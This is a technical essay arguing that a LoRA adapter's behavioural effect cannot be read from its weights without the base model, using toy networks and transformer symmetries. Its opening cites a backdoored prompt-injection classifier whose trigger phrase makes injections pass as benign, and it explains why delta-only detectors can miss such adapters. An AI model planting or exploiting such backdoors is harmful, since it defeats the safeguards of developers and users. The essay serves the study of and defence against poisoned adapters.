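# Why the behavioural effect of a small weight update cannot be read without the base model

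## Base models, weight deltas and adapters

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers called weights. Fine-tuning is extra training that changes those weights to suit a particular task, and the weight delta is the new weights minus the old. People often share a delta without the original model, which is called the base model. They usually share it as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a file that may take up only a few megabytes. To use an adapter, a person adds it to a copy of the base model and runs the combined model.

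Suppose a developer wants to protect an application against prompt injection, which is text that smuggles instructions to a language model. The developer finds an adapter on a public hub for Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open model. According to its description, the adapter turns the model into a classifier that labels each prompt as an injection or benign. The developer downloads the file and wants to work out from it what the adapter will make the model do.

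*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes an adapter trained on 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones. With the adapter applied, the base model classified about 95% of ordinary test prompts correctly, but it labelled every injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard, as benign. A hidden response of this kind to a chosen trigger is called a backdoor, and an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal it. Whether inspecting the adapter file could reveal it depends on how the weight delta acts inside a network.

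### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Most of its weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a vector x by a matrix W gives a new vector Wx, whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of x.

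Activations are the vectors the network computes as it processes a prompt. The weights stay the same across prompts, while the activations change with every prompt and token. A delta alters the weights, but it affects the output only by changing the activations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. Each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix converts the stream into a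 score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

The stream does no processing itself. One layer influences a later one by adding to the stream along a direction (a particular combination of the stream's entries) that the later layer's matrices read. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged set of axes. Leaving aside normalisation steps, one could rotate the whole stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. Any meaning a direction has, perhaps something as simple as "French" or "refuse this request", therefore comes from what the surrounding matrices write along it and what they do with it afterwards.

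### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the delta

In pretraining, a developer starts from random weights and adjusts them on a very large body of general text so that the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The base model is the one whose exact weights the delta is added to, and it may already have been fine-tuned. Lelle's base, for example, had already been trained to follow instructions.

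*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the method, writes the weights before fine-tuning as Φ₀ and the weights after it as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the weight delta. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) calls ΔΦ a task vector, the standard name in research on merging models. When fine-tuning can change every weight, ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights, which is 175 billion for GPT-3.

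The behavioural effect of a delta is the difference between the combined model's outputs and the base model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. This difference depends heavily on the inputs chosen. A clean adapter and a poisoned one have nearly the same effect on Lelle's ordinary test prompts, but they have opposite effects on the relevant label when the prompts contain the trigger.

### The LoRA update

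Hu and colleagues started from a hypothesis: the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, so a few directions can express it. They left the pretrained matrix W alone and trained two thin matrices beside it. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that sets the scale. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the combined model initially behaves exactly like the base. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards, a user can add the scaled product to W, which adds no running time, and can later subtract it to recover W.

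A 4096 by 4096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B each hold 8 × 4096 = 32,768 numbers, which makes 65,536 together, or one for every 256 in W. Their product BA is still a 4096 by 4096 matrix and can alter every entry of W, but only in very restricted patterns, because A first reduces the input x to eight numbers.

Those eight numbers show what each factor does. Write the rows of A as a₁ to a_r and the columns of B as b₁ to b_r. For an incoming activation x, the adapter adds

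(α/r) [ (a₁·x) b₁ + … + (a_r·x) b_r ]

to the output of the matrix. Each product aᵢ·x is a single number that measures how far the activation points along aᵢ. The adapter then writes the direction bᵢ in proportion to that number. A picks which base activations the adapter reads, and B picks which direction it writes. In *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a Bayesian variant of the method, A goes by the name of reduction matrix and B by that of reconstruction matrix, which fits the arithmetic.

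For example, let r and α both be 1, with a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 2). If the activation is (3, 5, 1), then a·x is 3 and the adapter adds (0, 0, 6). If the activation is (0, 5, 1), the same delta adds nothing, because a·x is 0. In a real network, the activation depends on the token and on everything the layers below have computed, including any changes from adapters in those layers.

The matrix an adapter modifies determines where its output direction goes. An adapter on an attention layer's query matrix changes which other tokens that layer attends to. An adapter on the last matrix of an MLP layer adds its output directly to the residual stream, where it is available to every later layer.

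Two adapter files can look quite different and still hold the same delta, because the rows of A and columns of B are not unique. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) note in *W2T* that for any invertible r × r matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A gives exactly the same product as B and A. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, removes most of this ambiguity by rewriting the delta as a sum of at most r components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength.

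### What an adapter file holds

An "adapter file" is a small folder. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, part of the documentation for a widely used fine-tuning library, describes two files that a loader needs. The weights file contains an A and a B for each adapted matrix, labelled by layer and matrix. The configuration file contains the rank r, the constant α, the list of target matrices, and a field for the name and revision of the base model. The folder also contains a readme for human readers. For a model of about 350 million weights, Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives the size of the adapter's weights file as 6.3 MB.

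An adapter's folder does not contain the base weights. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut the stored checkpoint for GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB, a factor of about ten thousand, but noted in a footnote that running the model still requires the 350 GB base. By their count, a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 GB instead of 35 TB, because they all share one copy of the base.

An adapter file refers to its base model by name, and that reference can be unreliable. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the loader reads the name from the configuration file, loads that model, and applies the adapter to it. But Hugging Face only recommends including the name, and the minimum configuration lists only the target matrices and the adapter type. Some published configurations leave the name field empty or give a folder on the author's own drive.

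The base model named for an adapter can also be wrong. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found a public adapter offered for Llama-3.1 that its maker had trained on Llama-3. The adapter loaded without an error because a check of matrix shapes cannot distinguish the two versions. It visibly changed the model's behaviour, but Aharon and colleagues call the change meaningless.

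### The claim in two parts

A delta's behavioural effect depends on the base. A and B fix the directions that the adapter reads and writes, but the base largely determines which activations arrive along the read directions and what later layers do with the adapter's output. Except in special cases, the effect therefore cannot be determined from a file that lacks the base weights. One such case is a delta of zeros, which has no effect on any base. Aharon and colleagues found a near-zero example, a supposed coding adapter with a total Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of 0.02. The adapters that passed their audit had norms between 1.07 and 16.62. With the 0.02 adapter in place, the outputs stayed within rounding error of the base model's.

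A small weight delta may work by selecting computation that the base model already contains. For example, if a model learned to write legal English during pretraining but seldom does so unprompted, an update might only need to strengthen the signal that triggers that style. The grammar and vocabulary would remain in the base model, so someone who read only the delta would not find them.

Early evidence that the effect of a weight update depends on the base model comes from the LoRA paper. Hu and colleagues took the query matrix in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers, together with a rank-4 delta for it, and measured how much of the original matrix lay along the delta's directions. The norm of that part was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest directions. The delta's directions were therefore more prominent in the base matrix than chance would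 predict, but far less prominent than its strongest ones. The delta's own norm was 6.91, about 21.5 times the 0.32 measured in the base matrix. Hu and colleagues suggested that the update may amplify features that pretraining had "learned but not emphasized".

That comparison covers the weights of a single layer and doesn't test how the amplified directions affect the model's output, so it is consistent with the idea of selection but doesn't prove it. Hu and colleagues also didn't expect a small rank to suffice for every task. They wrote that if the new task were in a language other than the one used for pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly do better. An update that selects among features the base model already has is of little use when the base lacks the features the task needs.

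### Why people want to read adapters from their weights

The developer with the downloaded classifier could sensibly run that one adapter to see what it does, but a hub has many more to test. Liu and colleagues report that Hugging Face's hub holds hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. They collected 958 usable ones for a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, and tested each on 62 tasks, for a total of more than 59,000 adapter-task pairs.

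Screening adapters by running them is difficult because there are so many, and because a run tests only the prompts that someone thought to include. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) argue that methods which need test inputs are impractical for screening thousands of adapters when nobody knows the trigger. Han and colleagues add that many shared adapters have incomplete descriptions, and that results from running them vary with the prompt's wording.

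These pressures have led to delta-only detectors, which classify an adapter from its weights alone, without using the base weights or running the combined model. Developers of these detectors usually choose to leave out the base to save money and time. The developer in Lelle's case also has the base weights, since the adapter is useless without them.

Han and colleagues argue that an adapter's weights in principle already encode what it does and how well it performs, and they trained a network to read such information from the weights alone. If they are right without qualification, the first part of the claim above is wrong. But every language adapter in their study was trained on the same base, Llama-3.2-3B, so the language examples never required the network to separate the delta's contribution from the base model's.

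## Why a delta's effect depends on the weights it is added to

Write θ for the base model's weights, Δ for a weight delta, and f(θ; x) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. For a language model, that output can be the list of scores for every token in the vocabulary. The behavioural effect of the delta on x is

E(θ, Δ; x) = f(θ + Δ; x) − f(θ; x)

E depends on θ as well as Δ, and an adapter file contains only Δ. In some networks the missing θ makes no difference. If a model consists of a single weight matrix W, so that f(W; x) = Wx, adding a delta changes the output from Wx to Wx + Δx. The effect is the difference between these outputs, Δx, which is the same for any W.

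With two matrices in a row, a delta's effect depends on the base weights. If f = W₂W₁x, adding a delta Δ₁ to W₁ changes the output by W₂Δ₁x. The base's W₂ may enlarge the change, reverse it, or remove it by mapping Δ₁x to zero. If a network's output varies continuously with its weights, a delta's effect is independent of the base weights θ for every base and every delta only if the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the weights. A network with several layers multiplies weights together, so it doesn't meet that condition.

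### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a delta-only detector that works for every base runs as follows.

1. The combined model's behaviour is a function of the sum θ + Δ.
2. For some question about behavioural effects, there are two bases and one delta such that the right answer is yes on one base and no on the other.
3. A delta-only detector has the same input in both cases, namely Δ, so it gives the same verdict.
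4. The detector is therefore wrong about at least one of the two combined models.

Randomizing the detector's output doesn't help. If a detector given only the delta outputs yes with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p on the base where the correct answer is yes and with probability p on the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. A bigger detector or more training data cannot lower that sum, because the input is the same delta in both cases.

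Premise 1 describes how a network runs, and premise 3 follows from the definition of a delta-only detector, so premise 2 is the one that needs support. Two bases that already behave differently would easily satisfy it, but the examples below use bases whose outputs agree on every input. These examples therefore also rule out a detector that receives the delta together with a complete record of the base's behaviour.

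This conclusion rules out only a detector that is right about every base and every delta. It does not show how often a detector would be wrong about the adapters people actually share.

### A dormant branch

Consider a network that takes one number x and returns

y = x + c·max(0, b)·x

The model has two weights, b and c. Its first term passes x through unchanged. Its second term is a branch that is on only when b is positive, because the ReLU function, max(0, b), equals b when b is positive and zero otherwise. The weight c determines what the branch does when it is on. We add the same delta to three base models, increasing b by 0.1 and leaving c unchanged.

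| Base weights | Base output | b after the update | Combined output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −0.05, c = 20 | x | 0.05 | 2x | x |
| b = −0.05, c = −40 | x | 0.05 | −x | −2x |
| b = −0.2, c = 20 | x | −0.1 | x | 0 |

Before the update, all three networks return x for every input x, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Adding a delta of norm 0.1 to each makes one network return 2x and another return −x, while the third still returns x.

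The bases with b = −0.05 differ only in c, which doesn't affect the output while the branch is off. Setting c to 20(s − 1) gives a combined output of sx, for any number s. The combined model's slope therefore can't be determined from the delta and the base's complete behaviour alone. Finding it requires either the base's weights or a run of the combined model.

Running the combined model at x = 1 is enough to show the delta's effect here because the network is so simple. In a language model, whether a unit is active usually depends on the prompt, so running the model shows only what happens on the prompts tried. A branch that no input can activate is an extreme case, but two base models can also agree on every prompt in a test set because none of those prompts activates the branch where they differ.

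In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) call the set of all weight settings that compute a given function the fiber of that function. One of their examples is a single unit that outputs ReLU(ax + b). The unit outputs zero on every input when its weights (a, b) are (0, 0) or (0, −1), so both settings belong to the same fiber. Adding 0.5 to b makes the unit at (0, 0) output 0.5, while the unit at (0, −1) still outputs zero.

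Reordering or rescaling units cannot turn (0, 0) into (0, −1), so Zhao and colleagues class this as a hidden symmetry. They also report a more general finding by Grigsby and others that two ReLU networks on the same fiber, which compute the same function, may differ in the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter that function.

### The same units in a different order

The dormant branch relies on weights that have no influence on the base's output. Base dependence also arises when every weight is in use. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

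y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

One hidden unit reads x₁ and has output weight +1, and the other reads x₂ and has output weight −1. The order in which a file stores them is arbitrary. The x₁-first copy has output weights (1, −1) and the x₂-first copy has output weights (−1, 1), but both compute the same function.

Two copies of a network both compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), but their files store the two output weights in opposite orders. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to the first output weight in each file. The copy that stores the x₁ weight first becomes 1.5·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), so it responds more strongly to x₁. The copy that stores the x₂ weight first becomes ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·ReLU(x₂), so it responds more weakly to x₂. On the input (3, 1), both copies returned 2 before the update, but the first now returns 3.5 and the second returns 2.5.

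A delta is a list of changes to numbered positions, and the numbering is meaningful only for a particular base. The same delta can therefore have different effects when added to different bases. This is separate from the ambiguity in the LoRA factors, where different factors produce the same delta.

The relationship between the two copies is simple enough to write down in general. Let T be a linear rearrangement of the weights that never changes the function, so that f(Tθ; x) = f(θ; x) for all weights and inputs. Then

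E(Tθ, TΔ; x) = f(T(θ + Δ); x) − f(Tθ; x) = E(θ, Δ; x)

Rearranging the base and the delta in the same way leaves the delta's effect unchanged. If only the base is rearranged, adding Δ to it has the same effect as adding T⁻¹Δ to the original base, and T⁻¹Δ is generally a different update from Δ. In the example, adding 0.5 to the second output weight of the x₂-first copy has the same effect as adding 0.5 to the first output weight of the x₁-first copy.

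### Symmetries of a transformer

A transformer has a great many rearrangements of this kind, though each comes with conditions.

The MLP layers are closest to the toy network. Reordering an MLP layer's hidden units doesn't change the layer's output, as long as the columns of the matrix that reads from them are reordered to match. A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that each MLP layer's order is independent of the others'. Rotations mix units together, which does change the output. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each hidden unit separately, so mixing the units before it gives a different result from mixing them after it.

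Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which one set of hidden values multiplies another. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list an extra way to change a gated MLP's weights without changing its output. One can multiply each unit on the ungated side by any nonzero number and divide by the same number in the next matrix.

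An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The layer adds up the heads' results, so their order doesn't matter. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that a head's behaviour depends only on two products, query times key and value times output. Multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix M and the output matrix by M⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged.

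The original and altered bases behave identically until the same delta Δ is added to the output matrix alone. The delta's contribution passes through the value matrix W_V and then Δ in the original base, but through W_V, then M, then Δ in the altered one.

Only some reorderings of an attention layer's weights preserve its output, as a small numerical check in *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) illustrates. Exchanging two complete heads preserved the output, but exchanging a single coordinate between heads changed it, as did reordering the query coordinates without reordering the key coordinates to match. An attention layer with two heads of width four has 663,552 reorderings that preserve its function. Each head allows 24 orders of its query-key coordinates and 24 of its value-output coordinates, which makes 576 combinations per head, and the two heads can also be swapped, so the total is 576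 × 576 × 2.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current open models use, removes much of the query-key freedom. RoPE rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the distance between two tokens. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this places a rotation between the query and key matrices. A change to one matrix and its inverse on the other then cancel only if the change commutes with the rotation at every distance.

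With RoPE, the only changes to a head's query and key matrices that leave its behaviour the same are a rotation and a scaling within each pair of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) states that this limit holds exactly when every pair turns at a different rate. If several pairs share a rate, more changes are possible. For a head of width 128, the limit reduces the number of adjustable values in these changes from 16,384 to 128. The equivalent changes to the value and output matrices keep all 16,384 because RoPE doesn't act on those matrices.

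Tran and colleagues also consider whether attention can contain anything like the dormant branch. For attention without RoPE, they cite a theorem that if two layers compute the same function, one is a rearrangement of the other by the symmetries above. The theorem requires every matrix to have full rank and no two heads to have the same query-key product. They regard these as mild conditions that almost all weight settings meet, and they prove a counterpart for attention with RoPE. So if two attention layers, taken alone, agree exactly on all inputs, they nearly always differ only by such a rearrangement. The theorems don't cover layers that agree only on the inputs tested.

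#### Relabelling the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues describe a residual stream that can be rotated freely, but they leave out normalisation, which limits the allowed changes of coordinates in a real model.

Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. A rotation preserves this size but mixes coordinates that have different gains. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that when the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only rotations and reflections that keep the gains as separate per-coordinate numbers are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which flipping only some of the signs would alter, so it permits reordering and flipping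 every sign together.

Multiplying the normalisation gains into the matrices that follow restores full rotational symmetry. Li and Shen do this before aligning models, and add a centring step for LayerNorm. The model still computes the same function, but its weights differ from the published ones.

Sweeney checked the gains in five public checkpoints and found no two coordinates with equal gains at every normalisation step. He then relabelled seven models according to the rules, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their scores changed by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. When he broke the rules by flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the discrepancy was 105.8.

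In the same paper, Sweeney carried out the toy example of the reordered units on a real language model. The experiment used a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B that classifies the sentiment of sentences with an accuracy of 0.945. Sweeney relabelled the base's residual stream by reordering its coordinates and flipping signs. Relabelling the adapter to match means changing only A for matrices that read from the stream and only B for matrices that write to it. With the adapter relabelled correctly, accuracy was 0.944. With the coordinates in the right order but the sign flips left out, accuracy fell to 0.523, about the same as the base with no adapter.

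Sweeney derives how large the error in the delta is when the signs are missing. A column with the wrong sign is off by twice its length, so it adds four times its squared length to the squared error. If half the signs are negative at random, the total squared error is about twice the squared norm of the delta, which makes the error larger than the update.

Getting the same effect on a different base therefore usually requires a different delta. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) frames its problem as taking a delta for one model and constructing a new one that has an analogous effect on another.

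### The first-order formula and where it fails

There is a standard way to estimate E without running the combined model, provided that one has the base. For a small enough delta,

f(θ + Δ; x) ≈ f(θ; x) + J(θ, x)·Δ

with Δ written out as one long list. J is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight, whose entries are the rates at which the outputs change as each weight changes. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses this formula for a single layer. It cites a proof that the approximation holds throughout training for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights and a squared loss, as well as some empirical support for pretrained language models.

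The estimated effect is J·Δ, and J is computed from the base weights, so the same Δ can have different effects on different bases. In the network with reordered units, the output's rate of change with respect to the first output weight is ReLU(x₁) in the x₁-first copy and ReLU(x₂) in the x₂-first copy. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives the two effects found earlier. The estimates are exact here because the output is linear in that weight.

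Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, apply the same expansion to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Adding a delta to a new base changes the loss by approximately g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the new base, so the delta lowers the loss if it points against g and raises it if it points along g. A delta trained on one base points roughly against that base's gradient, but it need not point against the gradient of another base.

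The formula can fail when the branch is dormant. Below zero, max(0, b) is flat, so the output's rate of change with respect to b is zero. The rate with respect to c is max(0, b)·x, which is also zero. The Jacobian is therefore zero on every input for all three bases, and the formula predicts that the delta will have no effect on any of them. That is right for b = −0.2 and wrong for the other two. Knowing the base's Jacobian helps no more here than knowing its behaviour, because both are the same for all three networks.

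J describes the base model only at the weights where the update begins. The delta moves b from −0.05 to 0.05. Half the delta would bring b to zero and leave the output unchanged, while the whole delta doubles the output. A formula that is linear in Δ cannot reproduce this, because it always gives half the delta half the effect.

Many current models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, but rounding off ReLU's sharp corner changes little. For example, log(1 + e^(200b))/200 is a smooth curve that follows ReLU closely. If it replaces max(0, b), then at b = −0.05 and c = 20 the first-order formula predicts a change of about 0.00009x, while the true change is x.

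In general, the accuracy of the first-order formula depends on how fast the gradient varies. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) proves limits on the gap between a fine-tuned model and a linearised one, which obeys the formula exactly. The proof assumes that, near the base weights, the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. ReLU breaks this assumption because its gradient jumps at the corner. The smooth version satisfies it, but only with a multiple so large that the limits are too loose to be of much use.

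Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also measured the gap on RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA and a penalty that pulls the weights towards the base. On the sentiment task SST-2, the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models differed by 2.79 with no penalty and by 1.71 with the strongest one. With a weak penalty, the weights stayed closer to the base (a distance of 1.59 instead of 2.52), but the output gap rose to 3.40.

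These figures don't test the formula alone, because the linearised model was trained separately and ended up with different weights. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning doesn't always stay in the regime where linearisation works. The first-order formula gives a useful estimate to someone who has the base model, and the accuracy of that estimate also depends on the base model.

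### Objections

The pairs of bases above were built for this argument, and nobody publishes a language model and a relabelled copy of it. Sweeney also found that models descended from one base mostly keep its coordinates in the same places, so an accidental relabelling between, for example, a base and its instruction-tuned version is unlikely. This does not undermine the argument, because premise 2 needs only one pair. But it does limit the practical conclusion, since two-weight networks can show that a universal delta-only detector is impossible, but not that a particular one will often fail.

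Real base models tend to differ more than the ones in these examples. Between model generations that were pretrained separately, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Sweeney could find stable matches for only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) added a delta for reading house numbers to a differently pretrained image model. Accuracy fell by 22 points, but it rose by 3.6 points when they reordered the delta to suit the new base. Real models that perform similarly in tests can also respond differently to fine-tuning. Some transfers between bases do work, but exactly when they work is still an open question according to *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026).

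An adapter's configuration file normally gives the name of its base model. A detector that uses the name to fetch the base weights has the second argument of E and can in principle work out the effect, but it is then a function of both θ and Δ, not a delta-only detector. A detector that uses the name only to choose among rules learned from earlier adapters has information about the bases it was trained on, but none about a new one. The name can also be absent or wrong.

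A subtler version of this reply relies on the delta itself instead of the name. A delta is trained on one base and may carry traces of it, if only in the sizes of its matrices. If every delta in circulation could belong to only one base, premise 2 would never apply in practice. Matrix sizes alone can't identify the base, since Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 have the same ones. Even if a detector could identify the base perfectly, predicting the update's effect would still require knowing what that base does with it.

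The argument by premises does not apply when every adapter under inspection is for the same base, with exactly the same weights. θ is then a constant, so E depends only on Δ and the input, and two different effects on the same input always come from two different deltas. The objection that the delta completely determines the effect is therefore correct for a fixed base. This was the case for Han and colleagues' network, whose language adapters all shared one base.

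That the delta determines the effect doesn't make the effect easy to find. Fix the toy base at b = −0.05 and c = 20, and consider deltas that add some amount δ to b. The effect is

20·max(0, δ − 0.05)·x

which depends on δ alone. But 20 and 0.05 are facts about the base, and a detector without the base's weights has to infer them from deltas whose effects someone has already measured. If all those examples have δ below 0.05, every one of them has no effect, and nothing in the data points to the threshold or to what lies beyond it. A detector could fit the examples perfectly and still be wrong about δ = 0.1. How well a detector does on a fixed base is therefore an empirical matter, and it depends on which deltas it has seen.

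The base must also stay fixed, and people often combine adapters. For two deltas applied together,

E(θ, Δ₁ + Δ₂; x) = E(θ, Δ₁; x) + E(θ + Δ₁, Δ₂; x)

so the effective base for Δ₂ is θ + Δ₁. On the same toy base, a delta that adds 0.03 to b leaves the branch off and has no effect. A second delta of 0.03 has no effect on that base either. Together they bring b to 0.01, and the output becomes 1.2x. A detector could be right about each delta separately and wrong to conclude that the pair is harmless.

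## What counts as a small delta

People call a delta small when its file is small next to the base model (an adapter may take up only a few megabytes), when its entries are close to zero, when its rank is low, or when training adjusted only a few numbers to produce it. A delta can be small in one of these senses and very large in another.

### Norm, rank, trained numbers and bits

The norm measures how far the weights move. The rank of a change to one matrix is the number of independent input directions it acts on. The number of trained parameters is how many values training could adjust. The information in a delta, in bits, is the length of the shortest file from which a program fixed in advance could rebuild it. The table compares five changes to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, counting 16 bits for each trained number and one bit for each coin flip.

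| Change to the matrix | Norm | Rank | Numbers to choose | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract 0.000001 at every entry, by coin flip | 0.004 | 4096, almost certainly | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| Add 1 to every entry | 4096 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Add 0.001 to every diagonal entry | 0.064 | 4096 | 1 | 16 |
| Add 10 to one entry | 10 | 1 | 1 | 40, of which 24 give the position |
| Add a rank-8 LoRA product of norm 1 | 1 | 8 | 65,536 | about 1 million |

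The coin-flip delta has the smallest norm in the table and takes the most information to specify, about two megabytes. Adding 1 to every entry gives the largest norm, although the change has rank 1 and takes only one number to specify. The diagonal change also takes one number to specify but has full rank.

Such tiny changes survive only if the number format of the weights is precise enough. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in 32-bit format are about 0.000000002 apart, so a change of 0.000001 survives. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding erases the same change.

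The number of trained parameters also differs from the number of weights that change. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) points out that even a rank-1 update generally alters every entry of a matrix. It gives the number of independent ways to vary a rank-r matrix with m rows and n columns as r(m + n − r). For the LoRA product in the table, that is 65,472, which is 64 fewer than the number of entries in A and B. The difference corresponds to the 64 entries of the 8 × 8 matrix that can change A and B without changing their product.

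Even rank-1 LoRA on Llama3-8B trains about three million numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). A frozen basis, derived partly from the base model's weights, turns those 13 numbers into changes across whole weight matrices.

Limiting a delta to k bits limits how many different effects it can have on any given base, but not how large each effect can be. There are at most 2ᵏ such deltas, so they can produce at most 2ᵏ different combined models from that base. Even a single bit can encode whether to add a delta that ruins the model.

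The number of trained parameters is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 individual weights of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on multiple-choice science questions. When they chose the weights at random within certain MLP matrices, accuracy rose from 60.65% to 64.18%, though they ran this control only once. When they chose unusually large weights instead, accuracy fell to 26.30%, about what guessing would give.

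### Rescaling the layers

The norm may seem the most natural of the four measures, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Take a ReLU network with one hidden unit:

y = w₂·max(0, w₁x)

For any positive α, max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z). Multiplying w₁ by α and dividing w₂ by α therefore leaves the output unchanged on every input. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function.

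Suppose we want to raise the output by 10% by changing one weight. In the (1, 1) copy, this takes a delta of norm 0.1. In the (100, 0.01) copy, we can add 0.001 to w₂ or 10 to w₁. So deltas with norms from 0.001 to 10 have the same effect on the same function, and a larger α would widen the range.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this rescaling to criticize measures of flatness, which describe how little the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. Under most definitions, rescaling can change a network's flatness arbitrarily without changing its function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) extends the rescaling to layers with biases, which must be multiplied by the same α as the weights in their layer. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) allows a separate scale for each hidden unit of a general ReLU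 network.

The choice of scale also affects training. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives an example of two equivalent networks that compute very different functions after one step of gradient descent. The same happens with the one-unit network. If each weight increases by 0.1 times the output's rate of change with respect to that weight at x = 1, the (1, 1) copy moves to (1.1, 1.1) and returns 1.21, while the (100, 0.01) copy moves to about (100, 10.01) and returns about 1,001.

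Transformers that don't use ReLU have similar freedom, through the rescalings of attention heads and gated MLPs described earlier.

Dividing the delta's norm by the norm of the matrix it changes partly solves the problem. In the one-unit network, all three deltas change their weight by 10%. But computing this relative norm requires the base weights, and the result still changes when hidden units in the same layer are scaled differently. It also does not depend on the delta's direction.

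### Measuring a delta by the base's sensitivity

A measure that reflects behaviour has to weigh each change by how strongly the base responds to it. The first-order formula puts the change in output on an input x at J(θ, x)Δ, where J is the Jacobian. The squared length of that change is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, where the superscript T means swapping rows and columns. Averaging over a chosen set of inputs gives

ΔᵀGΔ, with G = the average of J(θ, x)ᵀJ(θ, x)

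For a weight update Δ, the square root of ΔᵀGΔ estimates the root-mean-square change in the output. The matrix G is computed from the base weights and the inputs, so an adapter file doesn't contain it.

Take a base with two weights and

G = diag(10000, 0.01)

which means 10,000 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A network with the two outputs 100θ₁ and 0.1θ₂ has this G. The delta (0.1, 0) gives 10,000 × 0.1² = 100, so the output changes by 10. The delta (0, 0.1) has the same norm but gives 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a change of only 0.01. Even (0, 10), whose norm is a hundred times larger, changes the output by just 1.

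This measure also handles the rescaled ReLU network correctly. At x = 1, the Jacobian of the (100, 0.01) copy is (0.01, 100). Adding 10 to w₁ or 0.001 to w₂ changes the output by an estimated 0.1, as does adding 0.1 to either weight of the (1, 1) copy.

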